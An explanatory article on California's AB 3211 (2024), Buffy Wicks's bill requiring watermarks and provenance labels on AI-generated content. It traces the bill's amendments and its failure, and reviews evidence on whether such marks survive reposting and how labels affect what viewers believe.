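# California's AB 3211 (2024): Buffy Wicks's bill on watermarking and labeling AI-generated content

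## Why the bill was written and the technology it relied on

Assembly Bill 3211 (AB 3211) was a California bill intended to help people tell AI-generated images, video and audio from genuine recordings. It would have required AI companies to mark what their systems make, large online platforms to show those marks to users, and makers of cameras and phones to offer a way to mark real recordings. Buffy Wicks, a Democrat in the State Assembly, introduced it on 16 February 2024, according to the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). It passed the Assembly 62 to 0 but did not become law because the session ended on 31 August without a Senate floor vote.

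Wicks represents the East Bay from Oakland to Richmond, including Berkeley (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Biography*). She joined the Assembly in 2018 and became chair of its Appropriations Committee in late 2023, a post that made her one of the chamber's most powerful Democrats, according to CalMatters' *Buffy Wicks*.

AB 3211's sponsor, which in Sacramento usually means an outside group that promotes a bill, was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). California Common Cause, a pro-democracy group, launched CITED in November 2023, according to Common Cause's *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Laws to Address Unregulated AI's Threat to Democracy*. AB 3211 was the broadest of the four bills in CITED's 2024 package. Two of the others, AB 2655 and AB 2839, dealt only with election deepfakes, and SB 1228 would have made social media companies flag influential accounts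 whose owners gave no identity information. According to CITED's *Our Agenda*, AB 3211 was meant to let people know "which images, video, and audio were digitally created", when, and by whom. CITED modeled it on rules then coming in the European Union's AI Act. To show public demand, Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI's Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles* pointed to a November 2023 poll in which 84% of California voters were concerned about digital threats to elections and 73% thought the state had a responsibility to act, though these figures do not measure support for watermarks.

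Wicks's own list of harms was wider, covering financial scams, nonconsensual intimate images, disinformation (especially about elections and public health) and the erosion of trust in online information. Her statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing. Committee staff added that a company in Hong Kong had lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake, including the chief financial officer. They also cited a school in Southern California where administrators had identified sixteen eighth-graders as victims of AI-generated images.

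The bill's March text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), also cited the $8.8 billion that people reported losing to scams in 2022. That total covers scams of every kind, in a year when few people yet used generative AI, and doesn't measure AI's share of the losses.

In June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) raised a second problem with the loss of trust. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". It matters for the bill's design because marking AI output doesn't help someone with a real recording that nobody believes.

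### The election-year argument

Much of the urgency nonetheless came from elections. Assembly staff called 2024 a major election year, with votes in at least 64 countries that were home to close to 49% of the world's population. *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, by Tong for Reuters, put the share at a third, so the figure evidently depends on what one counts. In late January, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. Nobody knew how many stayed home because of the calls.

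The other main example came from Slovakia, where a recording spread online days before the 2023 election. In it, a leading candidate seemed to boast of having rigged the vote. In another recording, he seemed to talk about raising the price of beer. He lost to an opponent who favored closer ties with Moscow. Assembly staff wrote that the audio "influenced" the election, but the sequence of events doesn't establish that. Wicks's March text said only that the recording may have skewed the result.

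The robocall is an odd example to use in support of AB 3211, because the bill's platform duties covered social media, video, messaging, advertising and search services, not ordinary phone calls. A hidden watermark might have helped investigators trace the voice generator, but the person answering the phone would have seen no label. Common Cause later named AB 2839, the bill on deceptive campaign material, as a law that would have dealt with the robocall.

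Even on its earliest proposed schedule, AB 3211 would have taken effect too late for the November 2024 election. That schedule set a start date of 1 February 2025 for AI companies and a month later for platforms. Lawmakers could have used an urgency clause to speed it up, as they did with AB 2839, which took effect as soon as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. AB 3211 had no such clause, and by August 2024 its start date had slipped to July 2026, after the next election and legislative cycle. That same month, in Common Cause's *Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Score Major Legislative Win*, the group's California director, Jonathan Mehta Stein, was still promoting the package that included AB 3211 by saying "We can't afford to wait for another election or legislative cycle".

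Research since then gives the election argument less support than its advocates expected. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI-made political content from the 2024 elections worldwide. It identified the purpose of the AI in each case and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses were not deceptive, according to a summary that Schneier quoted with approval in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. For each of the 39 cases intended to deceive, Reason reported, a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have done the job for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

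This is decent evidence about what people used AI for, but weaker evidence about harm. The database leaves out any cases its compilers missed, and a count of cases can't show how many voters each one reached or persuaded. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand fakes would also be expensive. But the cost estimate weakens the case for a bill aimed mainly at AI output, because a fake made by hand can mislead voters just as well and carries no AI company's watermark.

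The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly concluded from a review of the research that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because hidden and derogatory uses carried legal and reputational risks. A label adds little to content whose creator already makes the use of AI obvious, but a labeling rule might restrain creators who worry about their reputations.

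These findings may already be dated. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, 2026) describes far more deepfakes in politics, and quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University warning that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems" because the technology moves so fast. In 2024, though, the election was probably the weakest reason for the bill. The scams and fabricated nude images, which occur whether or not there is an election, made a stronger case.

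### The three-step plan

Assembly staff proposed the same three-step remedy for all of these harms: label everything that generative AI produces "fake", label everything that cameras and other recording devices capture "real", and make online platforms display the labels prominently. They wrote that this would solve the problem in principle. They conceded that each step faced technical and legal hurdles but saw "no real alternative", because nobody could build a tool that perfectly identifies AI-generated content.

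Each step covers a gap that the others leave. If only AI companies add marks, a viewer can't tell whether an unmarked picture is a genuine photograph or came from a tool whose maker ignored the rule. A mark from the camera provides evidence that a photograph is genuine, which is also how the plan addresses the liar's dividend. Neither mark helps a person scrolling through a feed unless the platform reads it and displays it.

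Staff used "fake" and "real" as shorthand, but the terms were slightly misleading. The marks carry provenance data, which records where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. A story or caption can be true or false whether the picture with it is AI-generated or a genuine photograph.

After AB 3211 failed, California pursued the plan through other laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) described much the same three steps as state policy, but the second step was now to label "a significant portion" of real content instead of all of it.

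### How the marks work

Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a picture of a flooded polling place and plans to post it as news. The company that makes the generator, which the bill calls a "provider", can attach provenance data to the picture in several ways.

A watermark is embedded in the image itself. In a simple version, the generator slightly brightens or darkens certain pixels in a pattern too faint to see. One pixel isn't enough to reveal the watermark, so detection software compares thousands of them with the pattern and calculates whether the match is too close to be chance. Google announced SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, for images in August 2023 and extended it to video and text in May 2024.

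Watermarks reduce quality somewhat, and they are harder to hide in short texts and small images. Assembly staff gave the example of watermarking a text by including the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice in a document of tens of thousands of words, but the word would stand out in a 100-word snippet. A thumbnail of the polling place has the same problem, because fewer pixels have to carry the same message.

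Metadata is information stored in an image file separately from the picture itself. A camera's metadata might include the model, the time and the precise location of a shot. For an AI-generated image of a polling place, the generator could record the provider's name, the date and a note that AI made the image. Metadata can hold far more detail than a watermark, but anyone with basic software can edit it, and it can expose personal information about whoever made the picture.

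A digital signature shows who vouches for an image's metadata and whether the image or metadata has changed since it was signed. The provider's software reduces the image and its metadata to a short string of characters, then signs that string with a secret key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the date or repainted a corner of the image, the string no longer matches and the check fails. Someone can still delete the metadata and signature together, which leaves an ordinary file with no record of its origin.

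A digital fingerprint is a value that the provider's software computes from an image and stores in a database with the provenance data, leaving the image itself unchanged. Anyone who later finds the image can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. To be of much use, the fingerprint has to tolerate small changes to the image. Some methods give a completely different value if a single pixel changes, while others give similar values for similar images. The bill's June text called for the second kind, a value that could identify "identical or similar" content.

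Now someone takes a screenshot of the flooded polling place and posts that instead. The phone copies what is on the screen into a new file, and the three kinds of mark fare differently:

- The signed metadata is gone. It belonged to the old file, and the new one has only the phone's own metadata, such as the time of the screenshot.
- The watermark comes along at least in part, since it is in the pixels. Resizing and compression can blur it past recognition. Assembly staff wrote in 2024, and again in 2026, that common screenshot tools strip watermarks "relatively easily". That is fair for fragile watermarks; designers build the stronger ones to survive this kind of copying, and how well they succeed is in dispute.
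- The fingerprint record is safe in its database, where no screenshot can touch it. But it helps only if the copy still resembles the original closely enough to match, and only if someone runs the search.

Machine-learning detectors can also judge an image that has no mark. They look for subtle patterns that AI systems tend to leave behind and estimate whether AI made the image. Senate staff listed detectors alongside the other methods and noted that none is foolproof.

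Signed metadata is useful only if one company's software can read what another's has signed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a shared technical standard for this purpose. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021. Google joined in 2024, though the Senate Judiciary Committee counted it among the founders. By June 2024 OpenAI had announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model.

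The public name for C2PA's signed record is Content Credentials. On apps and websites that support it, a viewer can click an icon on the image to see who signed the record and when, which camera or program made the image, what edits the record lists, and whether generative AI was involved. That would be enough to expose the polling place hoax if the viewer had the original file and clicked the icon, but the screenshot would have no icon to click.

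Wicks's March text named Content Credentials as an example of the industry standards that cameras and platforms would have to work with. The April text referred only to "widely used industry standards" and still required AI companies to use watermarks. The August text let them choose among watermarks, metadata (signed or not) and fingerprints.

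## What the bill would have required and how it was amended in 2024

AB 3211 began as a placeholder that only tidied the wording of a state law on website privacy policies. Wicks introduced it in February and replaced it with the watermarking bill on 21 March. Five more sets of amendments followed, on 18 April, 10 June, 24 June, 22 August and 23 August. The versions collected by CalMatters show that the bill mostly shrank. The main exception was on 10 June, when Wicks added two databases of digital fingerprints and dropped some exemptions. By far the largest cuts came on 22 August, nine days before the session ended.

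### What the Assembly cut in April

The March text would have barred providers from releasing any AI system whose watermarking others could remove. Anyone can edit an open-weight model after downloading it, so the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that this amounted to a ban on open systems in California. They expected it to force California-based Meta's Llama 2 out of the state and to hurt small businesses, which often build on open models because training their own costs too much. The committee removed the provision at its hearing on 16 April.

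Providers of downloadable systems still had to test whether someone could disable the watermarking, but the bill no longer barred them from releasing a system that failed the test. The bill's definition of a provider included anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, so a person who removed the watermarking and republished the model might have broken the law.

The committee also cut a requirement that platforms disable the account of any user who posted realistic AI content without disclosing it. Staff thought the requirement raised substantial First Amendment concerns. The bill kept a warning to users, which the June text softened further to say that failing to disclose AI content "may be a violation of platform policy".

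The March text banned any tool capable of removing watermarks, which would have included ordinary photo editors. The April amendments limited the ban to tools designed for that purpose. They also dropped a provision, which staff did not discuss, that would have let the Department of Technology give independent researchers special access to study how well labels worked and how they affected users. No later version restored it.

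### The duties in June and August

The table compares the California Legislature's June text with its August text, the last version of the bill.

| Subject | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Makers of systems that generate images, video, audio, text or other digital content | Makers of publicly available systems that can produce realistic false depictions of people, objects, places, entities or events |
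| Marking AI output | An imperceptible and "maximally indelible" watermark | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate" |
| Public detection tool | A free watermark decoder, easy to use on a single item | The provider's own tool or a third party's; the provider may limit access for security |
| Adversarial testing | With outside experts, before each new AI system and every year | Under federal guidelines, before each new marking tool or method |
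| Providers' fingerprint database | A searchable online record of every realistic item generated | None |
| Vulnerability reports | To the state within 96 hours | No separate duty |
| Chatbots | A notice, and the user's consent before the conversation | None |
| Platforms covered | One million California users in the past 12 months | Two million unique monthly California users |
| Platform labels | Provenance data for all content, and whether it is synthetic | Provenance data detected in synthetic content |
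| Unmarked content | Detect AI content, question the uploader, and label the rest "unknown provenance" | Label it as having unknown provenance |
| Recording devices | An optional watermark, with no personal information by default | Optional provenance data, with the same privacy default |
| Older devices | An update, if technically feasible | An update, if technically feasible and secure |
| Hosting platforms | May not offer systems that fail to watermark | May not offer systems that do not let providers apply provenance data |
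| Removal tools | Ban on tools designed to remove watermarks | Ban on tools whose primary purpose is removal, in a way likely to deceive consumers |
| Annual report | An audited risk report from providers and platforms | A transparency report from platforms only |
| Start date | 1 February 2025 for providers, 1 March 2025 for platforms, 1 January 2026 for devices and reports | 1 July 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of annual global revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 per violation if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |

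### AI companies

In the June text, a "maximally indelible" watermark was one designed to be as hard to remove as the best current techniques and industry standards allowed. This left little room for trade-offs, even though a stronger watermark can make a picture worse. The August text let providers take into account the quality of the content, the accuracy of the provenance data and what the industry accepted as robust. A company that followed a weak but widely accepted standard would have had a good defense.

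Both texts ranked the information a mark should communicate, starting with the fact that AI had made the content and then the provider's name. The June text, which used the ranking when a sample was too small to hold everything, next listed the system's name and version, the time and date, and which portions were synthetic. The August text dropped the system's name and version, and required the date and the synthetic portions only where the technique made them feasible.

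The August text applied to fewer companies, but if a company's generator could make a convincing photograph of a real place, the company had to mark every picture the generator made, including cartoons. The April text had let companies keep offering older systems without watermarks if a decoder could recognize their output with 99% accuracy, or if published research showed that the output could not pass as authentic. Wicks removed both exceptions in June.

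Both versions required testing to see whether someone could remove the marks or use the system to put false marks on content from elsewhere. For example, a person could run a genuine photograph through an AI tool and get back the same picture marked as synthetic. Under the June text, a provider had to publish summaries of its tests and send the full reports to the Department of Technology within six months. The August text shortened the deadline to 90 days but replaced the public summaries with summaries for accredited academic institutions that asked for them. It also let a company release new models without new tests, as long as the marking method stayed the same.

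The 96-hour reporting rule covered any material flaw that let someone wrongly add or remove marks. Providers also had to warn other companies with similar weaknesses and make reasonable efforts to tell affected users. The April version had set a 24-hour deadline and covered vulnerabilities or failures of any kind. After the 22 August amendments, only the test reports remained, and they had to address "material, systemic failures". A company that learned of a flaw outside testing, for example from a customer, would have had no duty to report it.

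The bill would also have required chatbot users to acknowledge, before a conversation started, that they were talking to an AI system. The chatbot would then have had to keep a notice on screen throughout the conversation or, on a call, speak it at the start and end. The April text exempted chatbots whose output nobody could mistake for authentic content, but the June text dropped that exemption, so even an obviously automated customer-service bot would have needed the user's acknowledgment.

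The amendments of 22 August removed the chatbot rule, both fingerprint databases, the 96-hour reports, platform detection, the questions to uploaders and every mention of text content. The new definition of synthetic content, "information, including images, videos, and audio", left the list technically open, but the bill no longer included a duty to watermark written text. The much smaller amendments of 23 August added the words "or disassociate", let providers refuse an academic's request if answering it would weaken their marks, and lowered the penalties.

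### Platforms, cameras and distributors

The June version of the bill placed almost as many requirements on platforms as on AI companies. Besides labeling content, platforms had to look for realistic AI-written text, offer users a way to digitally sign genuine content, and keep a shared database of fingerprints for deceptive images that lacked proper watermarks. Other platforms and the Department of Technology could search this database, but the public could not. The August version dropped all of these additional requirements.

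One August change seems to have weakened the plan for genuine recordings. The June version required labels to show the provenance data of all content, including a camera's mark on a real photograph. The August version required this only for provenance data "detected in synthetic content". Read literally, it no longer required platforms to show viewers the camera's mark, although a marked photograph would not have been labeled "unknown provenance". This may have been loose drafting, but displaying marks on real content was a third of the original plan, and the final wording did not clearly require it.

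The August text also would have required platforms to attach their own data to what they published: the platform's name, the date and time, and the words "unknown creation process" if the content had arrived without provenance data. For music, platforms would have had to show the artist, track and rights holder on screen instead of interrupting the song with a spoken label, unless AI had made the music or altered it without permission. Services that mainly offered professionally made films, television or video games would have been exempt.

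The rules for cameras, phones and other recording devices changed least. Users could choose whether to mark their recordings and what information to include, and the device had to tell them about these settings the first time they recorded. It also had to show when marking was on and offer the same choice in other companies' camera apps. Location and other personal information stayed out unless the user added them. In April, the bill required a basic mark naming the manufacturer to be on by default and a fuller one, with the user's name and the time, to be off. The June text merged these into a single optional watermark and set no default, so a manufacturer could have left it off until the user turned it on.

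The August amendments based hosting platforms' obligations on whether an AI system could mark its output, rather than on whether it did. A website could have offered a downloadable model that produced unmarked pictures, provided that the system allowed its maker to add provenance data "to the greatest extent possible". The amendments also expanded the definition of a hosting platform to include websites where people use AI systems without downloading them.

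Amendments greatly weakened the annual reporting requirement. The June version required both providers and platforms to assess the harm caused by synthetic content, including sexual images of children, nonconsensual intimate images, disinformation and plagiarism, and required independent auditors to check their claims. The August version required platforms to report on their moderation of deceptive synthetic content. It dropped plagiarism from the list of harms, made covering the others optional, and removed the audit requirement.

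### Room for C2PA

The August text did not mention C2PA, but its definition of provenance data suited the C2PA standard well. The data had to use state-of-the-art techniques "based on widely adopted and relevant industry standards". The bill now accepted signed metadata, the form that Content Credentials take, as an alternative to a watermark or a fingerprint. Content Credentials alone would almost certainly not have satisfied the June text, because metadata is not maximally indelible.

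It was unclear whether signed metadata would have counted as "difficult to remove or disassociate", because it is hard to forge but easy to separate from a picture. A company relying on Content Credentials alone would have had to argue that it met the industry's own standard of robustness, and a regulator might have disagreed. The June text required the Department of Technology to write regulations within 90 days of the law taking effect, which could have settled the question, but the Senate removed that requirement on 22 August.

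### Penalties and enforcement

Until 24 June the bill allowed a fine of up to $1 million or 5% of a company's annual global revenue, whichever was greater, for a single violation. Assembly staff calculated that Meta, which took in $134 billion in 2023, could have faced a fine of $6.7 billion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the penalties "extremely excessive", and Wicks agreed to a maximum of $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations and $50,000 for others. The 23 August amendments cut these to $100,000 and $25,000.

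At the final rate of $100,000 per deliberate violation, it would take 67,000 violations to reach $6.7 billion. No version of the bill defined what counted as one violation. If each unmarked picture counted, a popular image generator could pass 67,000 quickly. If a whole unmarked product counted as one violation, the $100,000 penalty would be minor for a large company.

The bill assigned enforcement to the Department of Technology, which mainly runs the state's own computer systems. Assembly staff questioned whether it was the right agency to do this. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned of costs "in the tens of millions of dollars annually", but the department's itemized estimate, reproduced in the Senate floor analysis, was $1.6 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that. The analysis does not explain the difference. Under the August text, penalties would have gone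 into a fund to help pay for enforcement, if the Legislature approved the spending.

### Two photographs under both texts

Suppose someone uses an AI generator to make an image of a candidate taking an envelope of cash, then posts a copy that has lost all its readable marks. On the same platform, a bystander posts a genuine photograph of the candidate at a rally, taken on a phone with marking switched off.

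Under the June text, the platform has to run state-of-the-art detection on both. If the detector identifies the fake, the platform labels it synthetic and can store its fingerprint so that other platforms can recognize copies. The generator's maker also has a fingerprint on file, which a suspicious viewer could search for. If the detector misses the fake, the platform labels it "unknown provenance" and asks the person who posted it whether it is synthetic. The label stays the same if that person lies and says no.

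The genuine photograph also gets the "unknown provenance" label, unless the detector mistakes it for AI output. The bystander's truthful answer to the same question doesn't change that either. Digitally signing the photograph would give it some provenance data, but the signature would show only who vouches for the picture, and the person who posted the fake could try to sign the fake too.

Under the August text, the platform does not have to run a detector or question anyone. It checks both photographs for provenance data using whatever methods are technically feasible, finds none, and labels them as having unknown provenance. It also records an "unknown creation process" for each. A platform could still choose to investigate further, but the law would require the same label on the fake photograph of the bribe and the real photograph of the rally. The June text offered a chance of telling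 them apart, but this depended almost entirely on the detector.

### How the bill ended

Three Assembly committees passed the bill with no votes against, and on 22 May the full Assembly passed it 62 to 0, with 18 members not voting. The full Assembly voted on the April text, which included the watermark mandate and the 5% penalties.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 8 to 2 on 18 June, after Wicks agreed to postpone every start date to 1 July 2026. Committee staff wrote that the delay would give the technology time to advance and the Legislature a chance to make adjustments the following year. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 10 to 2 on 25 June, and the Senate Appropriations Committee passed it 4 to 2 on 15 August.

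The bill gained supporters around the time it was amended in August. Adobe, OpenAI and Digimarc appeared on the Senate's list of supporters dated 25 August but not on the one dated 15 August. The listed opponents remained the same four business and technology associations and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy.

By 26 August the bill was ready for a final Senate vote. On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved it "at the request of Senator Gonzalez" to the inactive file, which holds bills that nobody is bringing to a vote. The bill's official history records no reason for the request. Industry opposition, the cost to the state and a lack of time on the last day are all plausible explanations. There is no roll call to show whether the bill had the votes to pass.

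## Whether marks and labels would expose deceptive content

AB 3211's supporters started from the limits of detection software, which has to guess from an image's appearance whether AI made it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that detectors still struggle with images from unfamiliar generators and images altered to fool them. Chatbots, which many people would ask even though they aren't built for detection, can be much worse. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of fake videos from OpenAI's own video generator, Sora, according to The Decoder.

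The company that runs the generator knows that its system made the picture and can record the fact immediately. NewsGuard also found that Google's Gemini recognized pictures from Google's image generator in five tests out of five, even with their watermarks removed. Presumably only the visible watermarks had been removed, since Google also embeds an invisible one called SynthID. Five tests is a tiny sample, but the result shows the advantage of recording a picture's origin when it is made.

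In a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wicks conceded that "no system is perfect" but argued that watermarks, behavioral analysis, adversarial testing and required disclosures would together make deception far harder and riskier. A coalition of supporters that included the union SEIU California made much the same argument to the committee. One of their examples was a set of fake photographs of an attack on the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the stock market. Few hoaxes would suit a label better, because this one worked only while people believed it. A label would help the victim of a fabricated nude image much less, because the image can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake.

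Wicks's argument relied on several safeguards working together. The April amendments dropped an explicit reference to analyzing users' behavior, as the successive digests collected by CalMatters show. The August amendments removed or weakened most of the other safeguards, which left the bill relying mostly on the marks to expose deceptive content.

### The critics' case

The bill's main opponents were a coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, that included the California Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), the coalition wrote that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available and had also inserted fake watermarks into images. The coalition concluded that these tools "help good faith actors act virtuously" but have limits against everyone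 else.

If that is right, an illustrator who uses AI openly would get a label on every picture, while a forger would avoid the label by removing the mark. Fake marks could do more damage. Someone caught on a genuine recording could circulate a copy with a false AI mark and point to the label as proof of innocence, which would give the liar's dividend official-looking support.

The coalition also predicted "notification fatigue," meaning that people would stop noticing marks if they became routine. It repeated this argument in TechNet's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), its letter on the August text, but no longer mentioned the Maryland research, perhaps because the bill no longer required watermarks. In the letter, the coalition asked lawmakers to put disclosure first while watermarking matured, which is in slight tension with its warning that too much disclosure would wear people out. It preferred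 that the bill target misuse of AI instead of AI content in general. Oakland Privacy, which opposed the bill separately, also wanted it to focus on especially troublesome content.

Dean Ball, then an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, thought the bill could make deception worse. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Ball described someone who strips the watermark from a fake, uploads it and calls it genuine. The platform would then label the fake as authentic, "presumably with a pleasant green badge". *California's Other Big AI Bill*, a version of the article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, added that existing watermarking standards "mostly do not work", particularly against people who intend to deceive.

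The claim about the badge was wrong. Ball seems to have read the 24 June version, which combined the "maximally indelible" watermark with a start date of July 2026. That version required platforms to label content "unknown provenance" if they couldn't find any provenance data, and Ball's list of the bill's labels included one for content with no watermark. The August text kept that label and gave platforms no obvious reason to create a green badge.

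Under the June rules, an uploader could try to make a fake credible by signing it as genuine, and the bill didn't explain how a platform should check. Ball's broader worry about a "false sense of security" applies even without a badge, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI images may assume that one without an AI label is real.

### Whether the marks survive

The Maryland results concerned the watermarks available by early 2024. In more recent tests of ordinary use, signed metadata did badly. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its Content Credentials when downloaded with Sora's own button but lost them when saved through the browser's menu. Indicator, which covers digital deception, had a similar result when its tester saved an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere. Neither tester needed technical skill, and a user could lose the metadata without noticing.

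Social media platforms remove metadata too. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Anyone who downloaded and reposted the video would have shared a file with no signed record of its origin.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test in September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. When they downloaded as many as the platforms allowed, most of the marks were gone. The marks that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, which for Google means SynthID.

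This is roughly what one would expect, since metadata is stored separately from the picture and a watermark is part of it. It also suggests that the watermark requirement dropped in the August amendments was valuable. On this evidence, ordinary Content Credentials would have had trouble qualifying as "difficult to remove or disassociate".

These findings don't address the coalition's point about deliberate attack, because nobody in the upload tests was trying to defeat a watermark. Two years after the bill failed, Rijsbosch and colleagues still describe machine-readable marks as often easy to remove. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also warned that a public watermark decoder makes removing watermarks "substantially easier". The August text addressed this problem by letting companies limit access to their detection tools. The upload tests used images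 and videos, so they don't show how well marks survive in audio recordings like the Slovak one.

A watermark can still be useful even if an expert can remove it. Many people who spread a fake didn't make it and have no reason to remove the mark, so a mark that survives reposting could reach much of the audience, unless the original forger removed it before sharing the fake.

Marks also help only if AI tools add them. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 15 of their 17 files. The other two, from the video and image company Luma, had only a visible watermark. AB 3211 would have covered gaps like these, at least for companies California could enforce it against.

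### Whether platforms show them

Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for marks embedded in AI content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Post and Rijsbosch and colleagues have checked such promises, and so has Indicator, which twice posted AI images and videos and counted the labels. It reported the second round in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

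| Test | What the testers posted | What platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 of 516 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
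| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 of 59 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labeling seems to have improved, but the four tests in the table differed too much to compare directly. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is the clearest example. Indicator's files came from three companies' tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten tools and uploaded only 17 files to Instagram, so each file accounted for about six percentage points.

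The September total also appears to include labels that Instagram and YouTube show only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. The only label in the Post's test was of this kind, so many viewers would never have seen it. It appeared on YouTube and described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI.

Some of the failures had mundane causes. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, compared the March results with the marks in the files. Meta's generator recorded the use of AI in ordinary IPTC metadata, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't appear to check. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, even though its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

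A legal mandate could plausibly fix this kind of problem. The August text allowed the "unknown provenance" label only when technically feasible methods found nothing readable, and reading a published metadata standard is surely feasible. David Evan Harris of UC Berkeley told Indicator that the March results showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously", though he helped write California's later AI Transparency Act and so isn't neutral.

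The 2025 tests and the March audit measured mostly voluntary labeling. By September 2026, European rules requiring AI companies to mark their output had begun to apply, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. None of this shows how platforms would have behaved under AB 3211's penalties.

Test uploads are also easier to label than much of the content the bill was meant to catch, because they come straight from the generator with their marks intact. To study posts outside such tests, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 using search terms such as "flood", "war", "trump" and "deepfake", and examined a random sample of 500 by hand. Only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on socially risky subjects had a label from the platform. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

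The 33% figure is the most worrying for supporters, though it is approximate. The researchers counted a post as generated only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They also included realistic video game footage and computer graphics made without AI, which no AI company would have marked. Some of the posts may date from 2023, before platforms had built much of their labeling. Even allowing for all this, platforms were missing a lot of deceptive content that had already reached a large audience.

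### What viewers believe

A label that survives and appears on screen must still change what viewers believe. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether AI labels do this in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,354 people. Participants judged whether news posts were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, which let the researchers see whether an AI label made people think harder about a claim or simply distrust any post that carried it.

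The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as Wicks wanted. But people also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, a mistake that would make a false caption on a real photograph more believable.

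Researchers had already seen something similar with fact-checking labels. When some posts carry a warning, people tend to trust the rest more, perhaps because they assume the unlabeled posts passed a check. This is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. A short public campaign explaining AI labels might therefore not be enough.

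The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing. Social media feeds also mix AI and human content, so how people interpret one label probably depends on how they think the platform treats the rest of the feed.

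False marks could also make authentic content less credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and Marquart showing that maliciously applied misinformation labels can have this effect, though that finding only indirectly supports the worry about forged AI marks.

Unlike these experiments, AB 3211 would have left very little content unlabeled, because anything without readable provenance data would have been marked "unknown provenance". In principle, this could have countered the implied truth effect. A fake stripped of its provenance data would not have looked as though it had passed a check, because viewers would have seen from the label that the platform didn't know where it came from.

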